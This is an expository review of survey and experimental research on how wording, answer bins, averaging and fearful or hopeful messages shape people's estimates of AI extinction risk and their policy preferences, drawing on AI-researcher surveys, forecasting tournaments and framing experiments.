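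According to Karger, an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had found by September 2024 that some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. It had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up.

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, used a design that would suit extinction questions, although their 1,147 participants forecast other quantities. Each person answered two sets of questions in one format, then answered the same sets in the other format four surveys later. If half the people start with each format, researchers can separate the effect of the format from the effect of answering twice.

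### What 2,778 AI researchers answered

Wording also changed the answers of AI researchers. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the extinction question.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
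|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%. A likely explanation, as with the conjunction fallacy, is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two groups' answers cannot both be sound estimates. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can double the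 median in this way. The 3.2-point gap between the means gives a better idea of the effect.

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question should lower the estimated chance of extinction. It lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points and did not change the median. Either researchers expect nearly all of the danger to come in that period, or they paid little attention to the date.

Wording had a larger effect on their forecasts of when machines would surpass people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when the question was about full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so beliefs about AI alone are unlikely to explain the 69-year difference.

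### The mean, the median and the five outcomes

On the first wording, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. The median is the middle answer, but a minority with high estimates can pull the mean well above it. For example, if 80 researchers answer 5% and 20 answer 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. A journalist could truthfully report that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance or that researchers on average see a 16% chance, and readers would get different impressions.

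Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Their previous survey, of 738 researchers in 2022, used the same outcomes.

| Long-run outcome (2022 survey) | Median | Mean |
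|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% |

Each researcher's answers had to add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 60%, so they can't represent the beliefs of a single "median researcher." On average, researchers gave 38% to the two extremes and 61% to the three outcomes between them. These add up to 99% because of rounding.

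In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A question that only let them choose between optimism and pessimism would have missed these mixed views.

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2023 as well, the same as for the first extinction wording. Partition dependence should make the figure lower when the question lists five outcomes. But "extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and researchers had to assume that very capable machines will exist. Both should raise the answer, so the effects may have cancelled out.

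### When 50% means "I don't know"

Some people answer 50% when they mean that they have no idea how likely an event is. In 1999 Fischhoff, who had run the car-diagram experiment, and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that this use of "fifty-fifty" gives surveys too many answers of 50%. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has checked this by asking people who gave themselves a 50% chance of reaching a certain age whether they thought living and dying were equally likely or were just unsure. Many said they were unsure.

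When most estimates are low, people who write 50% because they have no idea can raise the mean a lot. If 80 people put extinction at 5% and 20 such people write 50%, the mean rises from 5% to 14%, while the median stays at 5%. The researchers' mean of 16.2% would result if about a quarter of them wrote 50% and the rest wrote 5%. Real answers are more varied, and some researchers do think extinction is about as likely as not, so the calculation shows only how much a cluster at 50% could contribute.

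Some people write 50% when they mean "don't know." A two-way question about extinction makes this problem worse because of partition dependence, the tendency to start from an equal share for each option, which is 50% when there are two. Survey designers can offer "don't know" as an answer or ask everyone who writes 50% what they meant. Neither remedy justifies dropping the unsure respondents and reporting the rest as public opinion, since being unsure is also a view.

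### Answer bins

Many surveys ask people to choose a range instead of writing a number, and the ranges offered can change the answer. In a 1985 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, Germans reported how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% when the options ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". The respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale described an ordinary viewer.

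Ten equal bins from 0% to 100% would put the superforecasters' 0.38%, the public's 1 in 30 million and an estimate of 9% in the same bottom bin. A respondent who believes the chance is 1% might also see the bottom bin as an extreme answer and choose a higher one. If the bins were "below 0.001%", "0.001% to 0.1%", "0.1% to 1%", "1% to 10%" and "above 10%", the middle bin would end at 1%, and some people would probably choose lower answers.

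Analysts add a further error when they turn bins back into numbers. If they count everyone in the 0% to 10% bin as 5%, a person who believes 0.01% enters the average at 500 times her own estimate. This problem can affect any binned question, including the one used at Harvard in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Bins distort measured changes of mind less, provided the bins stay the same, but they miss changes within a bin.

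Labels such as "somewhat likely" avoid false precision, but people interpret them differently. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"), and neither label can be converted into a probability.

### Middle options

Pollsters also decide whether to offer a middle answer. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, by the Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected it to do more good than harm.

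The negative share is nearly the same in the two surveys, but the positive share is almost four times as high in Quinnipiac's. One explanation is that many people who mildly favour AI choose a middle answer when one is offered. The surveys also asked different questions, since Pew's was about excitement and Quinnipiac's was about whether AI would do more good than harm. In addition, Quinnipiac telephoned people, while Pew used an online panel. A proper test would randomly assign people to answer the same question with or without the middle answer.

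Question wording affects how far negative views of AI outnumber positive ones. In Pew's figures, concerned Americans outnumber excited ones by nearly six to one, while in Quinnipiac's, those who expect harm outnumber those who expect good by 1.6 to one. Every survey in Roser's comparison found more negative than positive views, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the wording.

Some of the 37% who chose the middle option in Pew's survey may be indifferent to AI, and others may be both very hopeful and very frightened. A researcher who gives sizeable chances to both extremes might well choose the middle too. A large middle group therefore does not show that people expect a moderate future. The five-outcome question avoids this confusion because respondents give a probability for each future.

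### Which estimates can be compared

Two extinction estimates are safest to compare when they differ only in the factor being studied. Unlike many pairs of published estimates, those from the tournament meet this condition reasonably well, because its experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same format over the same months.

| Comparison | What differs | Is it legitimate? |
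|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' 0.38% and AI experts' 3% in the tournament | The people | Yes, for these two groups |
| The public's 2% and its 1 in 30 million | Odds, examples and a second attempt | Yes, as evidence about the method, but not as a change in belief |
| Tournament experts' 3% and AI researchers' 5% | The people, the year, the event and the time limit | No |
| Researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2% | The way of averaging | Yes, to show how spread out the answers are, but not as a rise in concern |
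| Researchers' 5% and the 33% of Americans in the Ipsos poll | A probability and a share of people | No |

The tournament's figures describe only its participants, who were not a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk. Karger thought the participating superforecasters might also be more worried than superforecasters in general, because three had declined to join, saying the risks were not serious. The public respondents had signed up to a survey website, and Roser leaves such samples out of his comparison because they can give badly wrong results. In one such sample, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel.

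The stated chance of extinction depends as much on the event and deadline in the question as on who answers it. Grace and colleagues counted permanent and severe disempowerment alongside extinction, whereas the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The published estimates that Rose Hadshar compared with the tournament's results also have different end dates.

A later project by the institute shows how much wording can matter. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing rather than whether AI is dangerous, which the 2100 figures alone would not show.

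Wording changes can also affect trends. Pew's ratio of concerned to excited Americans rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026, but Pew introduced the 2021 question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew treats the answers as one trend. The rise is probably real, but part of it could come from the new wording.

Karger advises people who need a number for a decision to try the calculation with both groups' estimates. If a policy is worth adopting at both 0.3% and 3%, the dispute between superforecasters and experts does not affect the choice. If it is worth adopting only at 3%, the choice depends on an estimate that might have been different if the question had been worded differently.

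## Perceived risk after messages about AI catastrophe or AI benefits

Several research teams have tested how people judge AI's dangers after reading or hearing a message about AI, ranging from a single sentence to an hour-long public event. Almost every team gave warnings and good news to separate groups, so the results mainly show the effect of each half of the two-outcome framing on its own.

### Headlines about extinction, present harms and benefits

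In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each sample was randomly divided into four groups. One group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI's existential risks. Another read about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

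In February, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The table shows how much ratings differed between people who read the existential-risk headlines and the control group. The adjusted p-value is corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

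| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
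| Capability to cause immediate risks | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, which is 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the rise was only 3% of its range and was not significant after the adjustment. The effect looks real but small, and its size depends on the response scale.

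Capability ratings are a form of perceived risk. Ratings of how likely existential outcomes are within ten years would come closer to perceived probability, but the article's main text gives no matching figure for them. It also gives no figures for how much the benefit headlines changed any rating. A chart includes the people who read those headlines, and Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could calculate whether the headlines lowered concern about extinction.

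### Why Hoes and Gilardi reject the distraction claim

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that these warnings draw attention away from the harms AI already causes, a dispute that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses. If the warnings had this effect on individual readers, people would worry less about immediate risks just after reading them. Six of the seven changes for immediate risks in the table are increases, although only one of those is significant after the adjustment.

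The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate risks in May, which narrowly missed significance. It did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the June change of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi had also preregistered 69 hypotheses, enough to produce a few apparent effects by chance. The May result could still be real, since half of that sample was British and each person rated only one statement of each kind, but it is weak support for the distraction claim.

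Whichever headlines they had read, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The participants were recruited from a survey website, not sampled at random, but extinction also came last among the dangers listed in a randomly sampled Ipsos poll in October 2026.

Oddly, people rated the impact of existential risks such as human extinction, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate risks such as biased software. They probably gave both high scores, and the scale left no room to show the difference. The impact ratings are therefore not a reliable measure of how many lives people think are at stake.

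In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". His evidence concerns individual readers, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it does not show whether talk of extinction changes what institutions fund and regulate.

People who read only about extinction continued to worry about job losses and misinformation, which are among the intermediate outcomes that a choice between utopia and extinction leaves out. But most people had already heard of these harms. Readers may be less likely to think of an unfamiliar intermediate outcome, such as a grave but contained accident, if a message does not mention it.

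### Longer articles about benefits and risks

In May 2024 other researchers tested longer messages than the five headlines, using full-length mock news articles and a panel of 3,165 Americans that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone first read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read 426 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, and another read 405 words on how AI would make them worse. Neither article centred on extinction.

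The researchers asked what effect future AI would have on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. On a seven-point scale, readers of the hopeful article gave answers 0.40 points more positive than the control group's, and readers of the gloomy article 0.80 points more negative. When asked whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the hopeful readers moved 0.24 points towards the benefits and the gloomy readers 0.67 points towards the risks. The paper reports the same two figures for support for AI's further development, so one pair may be a copying error. The gloomy article also lowered trust in science to solve problems, by 0.22 points.

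The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 in the hopeful-article group and 877 in the gloomy-article group. If impatient people hold different views about AI, the control group could differ from the article groups for that reason alone. Comparing the two article groups with each other is safer, because both lost their fastest readers. They differed by 1.20 points on the question about AI's effects, which is large next to the changes that Hoes and Gilardi measured.

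The gloomy article changed readers' views two to three times as much as the hopeful one. Bad news may have a stronger effect, or the gloomy article may have contained more that was new to readers. A comparison of only two articles can't show which explanation is right. Good news does have some effect on its own. In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 people, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact made Americans more optimistic about it.

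### Before and after a talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied a longer and more personal message. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, summarising the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

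About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after it. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. After the event, 54 people gave the same answer as before, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This is a better guide to the size of the change than the median, which moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

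People who knew less about the arguments beforehand moved further.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people, so it may be chance. The rest of the pattern is what we would expect from Bayes' rule if the arguments were informative, since newcomers had more to learn from them. But newcomers are also easier to impress with bad arguments, which would produce the same pattern.

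Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share of people who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. People with little familiarity with the subject gained most, at 0.80 points. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. That may be right, but people would also feel surer if they had given a persuasive speaker too much weight. An hour's discussion of a question that specialists disagree about could just as reasonably leave a newcomer less certain.

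### What the Harvard figures leave uncertain

Kestin and Soares had no control group. Chance is a poor explanation for 29 people moving up and only 6 moving down, but the shift could have other causes. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and simply answering the same question twice can change people's answers. A second audience that heard a talk on another subject would have helped to rule out these explanations.

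The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same sentence. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people left early, the matched sample overstates the change. People also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when an hour of detailed argument may have made them feel they had known less.

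Soares was the speaker and an author of both the book and the study, and Kestin moderated the discussion. The article discloses these roles, but the result would be more convincing from an independent team, because the people who measured the audience's opinions had also tried to influence or guide the discussion.

The answer ranges may have raised the estimates too. Their seven midpoints average 50%, so people choosing at random would have produced a mean of 50%, almost the same as the mean before the event. That similarity does not show that anyone answered at random, but unsure people may have favoured the middle range, labelled "roughly a coin flip".

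Finally, respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers are conditional probabilities. Suppose a woman in the audience puts the chance of catastrophe at 70% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and thinks there is a 40% chance that nobody will. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%. A newspaper that reported her answer as a 70% chance of catastrophe would roughly double her overall estimate. The condition was the same in both surveys, so it does not explain the rise, but it makes the level of the estimates hard to compare with the 5% median among AI researchers.

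### Percentages in forecasts of job losses

In *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran seven online experiments with 1,907 people in China to test ways of describing mass unemployment caused by AI. In the first, everyone read a fictional forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. One group then read the figure again, another read a list of the industries that would lose jobs, and a third read the same list with a percentage beside each industry, such as 8% for logistics and 9% for sales. The percentages added up to 58%.

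The group that read the percentages felt less threatened by AI than the other two groups and thought large-scale unemployment less likely. The list without percentages made no significant difference. Support theory predicts that naming the industries would make unemployment seem more likely. Wu and colleagues suggest that everyone's judgment may have started from the 58% figure.

The percentages in the "probability frame" are shares of jobs, not probabilities, and every group saw the overall forecast. So the experiments show that breaking a total into smaller numbers calms people, much as research on the "unlikelihood effect" found for other risks. They do not show that stating a probability has this effect. Wu and colleagues explain the result by averaging, meaning that people judge several small numbers by a typical one instead of adding them up.

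The remaining six experiments compared only the two lists. People who saw percentages rated the threat 0.39 to 0.64 points lower on a seven-point scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The effect also appeared with only two categories, at 28% and 30%, so it did not depend on very small percentages. In the fourth experiment, the percentage group saw a worse forecast than the other group, 59% instead of 58%, but still rated AI unemployment less likely, at 56.8 against 62.0 on a scale from 0 to 100.

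The fifth experiment measured how comfortable people were with uncertain and complicated information. Among people who were comfortable with it, the percentages lowered perceived threat by 0.66 points. Among people who disliked it, the difference was only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who are comfortable with uncertain information process it in more detail, so its presentation is more likely to affect them.

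In the seventh experiment, people had to advise a friend looking for work. Those who had seen percentages were more willing to recommend jobs with high exposure to AI, such as insurance sales (an average of 3.70 against 3.17 out of 7). Perceived threat did not explain this difference, so feeling safer about AI is probably not why they gave that advice.

### The affect heuristic

A message about benefits can change how dangerous a technology seems even if it never mentions danger. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argued that people often judge risks and benefits by their overall good or bad feeling about something, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Someone who likes a technology tends to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and someone who dislikes it tends to do the reverse.

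People tend to rate riskier things as less beneficial, although in the real world risk and benefit tend to rise together because societies usually forbid things that are very dangerous and nearly useless. Finucane and colleagues first tested whether this tendency grew stronger when people had less time to think. They asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 when students had about five seconds for each rating and −0.12 when they had unlimited time. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people who skim a headline may rely on feeling more than people who read slowly.

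In their second experiment, more than 200 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short text that described each technology as having a high risk, a low risk, a high benefit or a low benefit. After students read that nuclear power was safe, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits. But when a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in only 45% of cases, did not move in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

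In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Describing a technology's benefits as high lowered its risk rating by 0.62 points out of 10. Describing its risks as high lowered its benefit rating by 1.01 points, and describing them as low raised that rating by 0.74. But describing its benefits as low did not make it seem riskier.

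Efendic and colleagues stress that neither they nor the original team showed that feelings cause these changes. Some may come from readers making sensible inferences. For example, the text praising nuclear power mentioned that it already supplies a substantial part of American electricity, and a reader could take its wide use as a sign that it is reasonably safe.

A change in how risky people rate an outcome doesn't necessarily mean a change in how likely they think it is. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found no significant relationship between how likely academic AI experts thought a projected development was and how risky they rated it.

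### What the heuristic predicts for a promise of both extremes

A message that describes both utopia and extinction gives people a reason to like AI and a reason to fear it. If people combine the two into one feeling, the promise of utopia should partly cancel the warning. Suppose a text about extinction raises AI's risk rating by 1 point out of 10, and praise lowers it by 0.62 points, as it did for the technologies in the replication. If the effects add up, a text with both the warning and the praise would raise the rating by 0.38 points. If praise alone raises AI's benefit rating by 1 point and the warning lowers it by 1.01, a text with both would hardly change the benefit rating.

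The reader would then finish the text thinking that AI is somewhat risky and about as beneficial as before, even though the speaker said it could be extremely dangerous and extremely beneficial. A reader could reasonably accept both claims, because a system that could cure most diseases might also be able to design new ones. But someone who judges by an overall feeling would find it hard to rate both the risk and the benefit very high.

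The affect heuristic implies that adding utopia to a warning makes AI seem less dangerous than the warning alone would. Partition dependence, however, implies that listing only two outcomes should raise most people's stated probability of extinction. Both effects could occur together because one concerns a probability and the other a rating of danger, so an audience might give a higher probability of extinction and still feel calmer about it.

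### Experiments that put both extremes in one message

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closest to testing a message of this kind. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 Americans from a nationally representative panel. One group read that AI could "solve many of the world's problems", a second read that it "could spell the end of humanity", a third read both statements in random order, and a control group read neither.

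| Study | Extremely bad outcome | Extremely good outcome | Both in one message | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Benefits, for a separate group | No | Capability, likelihood and impact |
| Mock news articles | No, everyday harms | Better lives, for a separate group | No | Effects on daily life, and risks against benefits |
| Kestin and Soares | Yes | Not tested | No | Probability of catastrophe, in ranges |
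| Wu and colleagues | No, mass unemployment | No | No | Threat and likelihood of job losses |
| Bingaman and colleagues | Yes | Nearly, a world with many problems solved | Yes | Support for AI |

On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the hopeful statement, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. The only significant difference, between the hopeful and frightening groups, was small (0.17 standard deviations). Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people pictures, which made no difference on their own. But support was lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening statement came with pictures of killer machines from films, and highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful statement came with pictures of Alexa and Siri.

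These averages allow a rough check on whether combining the two endings has an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. If it doesn't, support after both statements, minus support after each one alone, plus support after neither, should be zero. The result is 2.55 − 2.59 − 2.41 + 2.50 = 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.08, so there is no sign of an additional effect. The check is weak, however, because each message was one sentence long, the survey took place before most people had used a chatbot, and it measured support for AI instead of perceived risk.

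Two other experiments have similar designs. Efendic and colleagues gave 192 people information about both the risks and the benefits of the three technologies, but excluded them from the analysis because their answers could not show whether changing one rating alters the other. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a mixed article raised perceived risk more than a hopeful article but less than a fearful one. However, a hope appeal stresses that people can reduce a threat, which is different from promising utopia.

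A full test would have four groups read about extinction, utopia, both or neither, in texts as long as a news article. Researchers would ask participants to rate the risk and the benefit and to estimate a probability, then repeat the calculation above for each. The affect heuristic predicts a lower risk rating after both texts than after the extinction text alone.

### Applying the three tests for distortion

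The job-loss experiments come closest to comparing groups given the same information. A breakdown by industry adds detail but no reason to think the total less likely, and in the fourth experiment the group with the worse forecast gave the lower likelihood. That suggests distortion in at least one group but doesn't show which. However, the English translation attributes 28% of the replaced jobs to services and 30% to everything else, leaving 42% unexplained, and a confused reader might reasonably trust such a forecast less.

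This test does not apply to the other studies, because their groups had different information. The affect experiments are a partial substitute, since people changed their ratings of a risk after reading only about benefits. That change is a distortion only to the extent that the benefits carry no information about the risk, and the nuclear power example shows how hard it is to describe benefits without giving such information.

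The contradiction test requires several related probabilities from each person, and none of these studies collected them. An audience member at Harvard whose estimate moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range did not contradict himself, because he had heard new arguments in between. Asking the audience to rate the probability of several futures separately would have made the test possible.

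On the benchmark test, the Harvard audience ended further from the AI researchers' mean of 16.2% than it began. But the researchers' question did not include the "unimpeded" condition, so the audience's estimates are not comparable with that mean. Kestin and Soares could have asked the audience, before and after, what the typical AI researcher answered in the 2023 survey. If the audience's answer had moved from 10% to 50%, it would have moved further from the correct figure of 5%, whatever the true chance of extinction is.

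## Policy preferences after fearful and hopeful messages

A message about AI can change which policies people say they support, how highly they rank AI among their concerns, and whether they do anything about it. These can change independently, so an experiment that measures only one provides little evidence about the other two.

### Support, salience and willingness to act

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Among those who read no message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% said they would sign one of three online petitions about it. At the end of the survey, people who had chosen a petition received a link to it on Change.org. Only 320 people in the whole sample signed, roughly one in fifteen of those who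 had said they would.

Salience is different because it depends on which other issues AI competes with. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were American voters' top priorities shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections. AI had also ranked low in Jain's poll earlier that year. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in five countries also considered AI less pressing than problems such as war and unemployment.

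A voter can want safety tests for AI and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Legislators can then ignore AI with little fear of losing that vote, and lobby groups can shape the law more easily. So a message that raises support for safety tests by ten points may change policy less than one that moves AI from tenth to third on voters' lists of priorities. None of the experiments described below measured whether a message moved AI up those lists.

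### How bad as well as how likely

In the rough model of policy choice, a person has reason to favour a policy when p × r × L > C. A message can therefore raise support for a pause by raising L, how bad a catastrophe would be, even if p, its probability, stays the same. A promise of utopia could do this, because extinction takes away more if the future would have been wonderful.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this idea with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes:

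- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe kills everyone.

Most people ranked A best and C worst. The researchers asked those people whether the difference between A and B was greater than the difference between B and C. Going from A to B adds far more deaths than going from B to C, but humanity can recover from B and not from C. People who found the difference between B and C greater judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

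Other groups read altered versions of the outcomes. One version added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe that killed 80% of people. In the utopia version, survivors would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or sadness. Another version replaced the human deaths with mass sterility, and a fourth replaced them with zebra deaths.

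| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The table shows the share who judged extinction uniquely bad. In Britain, the reminder alone raised this share by 27 points, and the promise of a wonderful future added another 26. In the United States, the increases were 21 and 27 points. People who had not ranked the outcomes as expected did not answer the second question, and their number varied between groups. If we count them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British share still rises from 19% to 67%.

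This is a very large effect for a message experiment. The utopia version is close to the two-outcome framing because it contrasts a perfect future with extinction, but it also includes a third outcome, the catastrophe that kills 80%, and does not mention AI. Schubert and colleagues also did not ask these participants how likely extinction was or which policies they wanted. The experiment shows that a promise of utopia can change L, but it does not show how much that would change a vote on a pause.

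The change isn't necessarily a distortion, because extinction really is a greater loss if survival guarantees a near-perfect future. Schubert and colleagues suspect that people who read no additions often overlook the long term, which would make their judgments less considered. They found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad, whichever version they read.

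A speaker who treats utopia as the only alternative to extinction can lead listeners to overestimate L, the loss from extinction. Suppose Ruth, who puts extinction by AI at 2%, values a utopian future at 10 and any other future in which humanity survives at 1. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave an extremely good outcome a 24% chance on average and an extremely bad one 14%. If she accepts those figures and treats every extremely bad outcome as extinction, the chance of utopia is about 28% if humanity survives. Survival is then worth 0.28 × 10 + 0.72 × 1 = 3.5. If a speaker convinces her that survival guarantees utopia, she will value survival at 10. Her estimate of L almost triples, which affects her view of a pause as much as raising p from 2% to nearly 6% would.

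A promise of utopia also raises C, the cost of the policy, because a pause would delay the cures and the abundance. If Ruth cares about thousands of years of future lives, a delay of a few years matters little compared with a better chance of reaching them. If she cares mainly about people alive today, some of whom would die waiting for a cure, the same promise might turn her against a pause. Most participants who read no added text seem to have thought mainly about people alive today, so a promise of utopia could reduce support for a pause among much of the public while increasing it among people who think about the distant future.

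People who already work on extinction may find this hard to predict. Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting, and 95% did after reading about utopia. When such people say "extinction", they may mean the loss of the whole future, while most of their audience thinks of the deaths.

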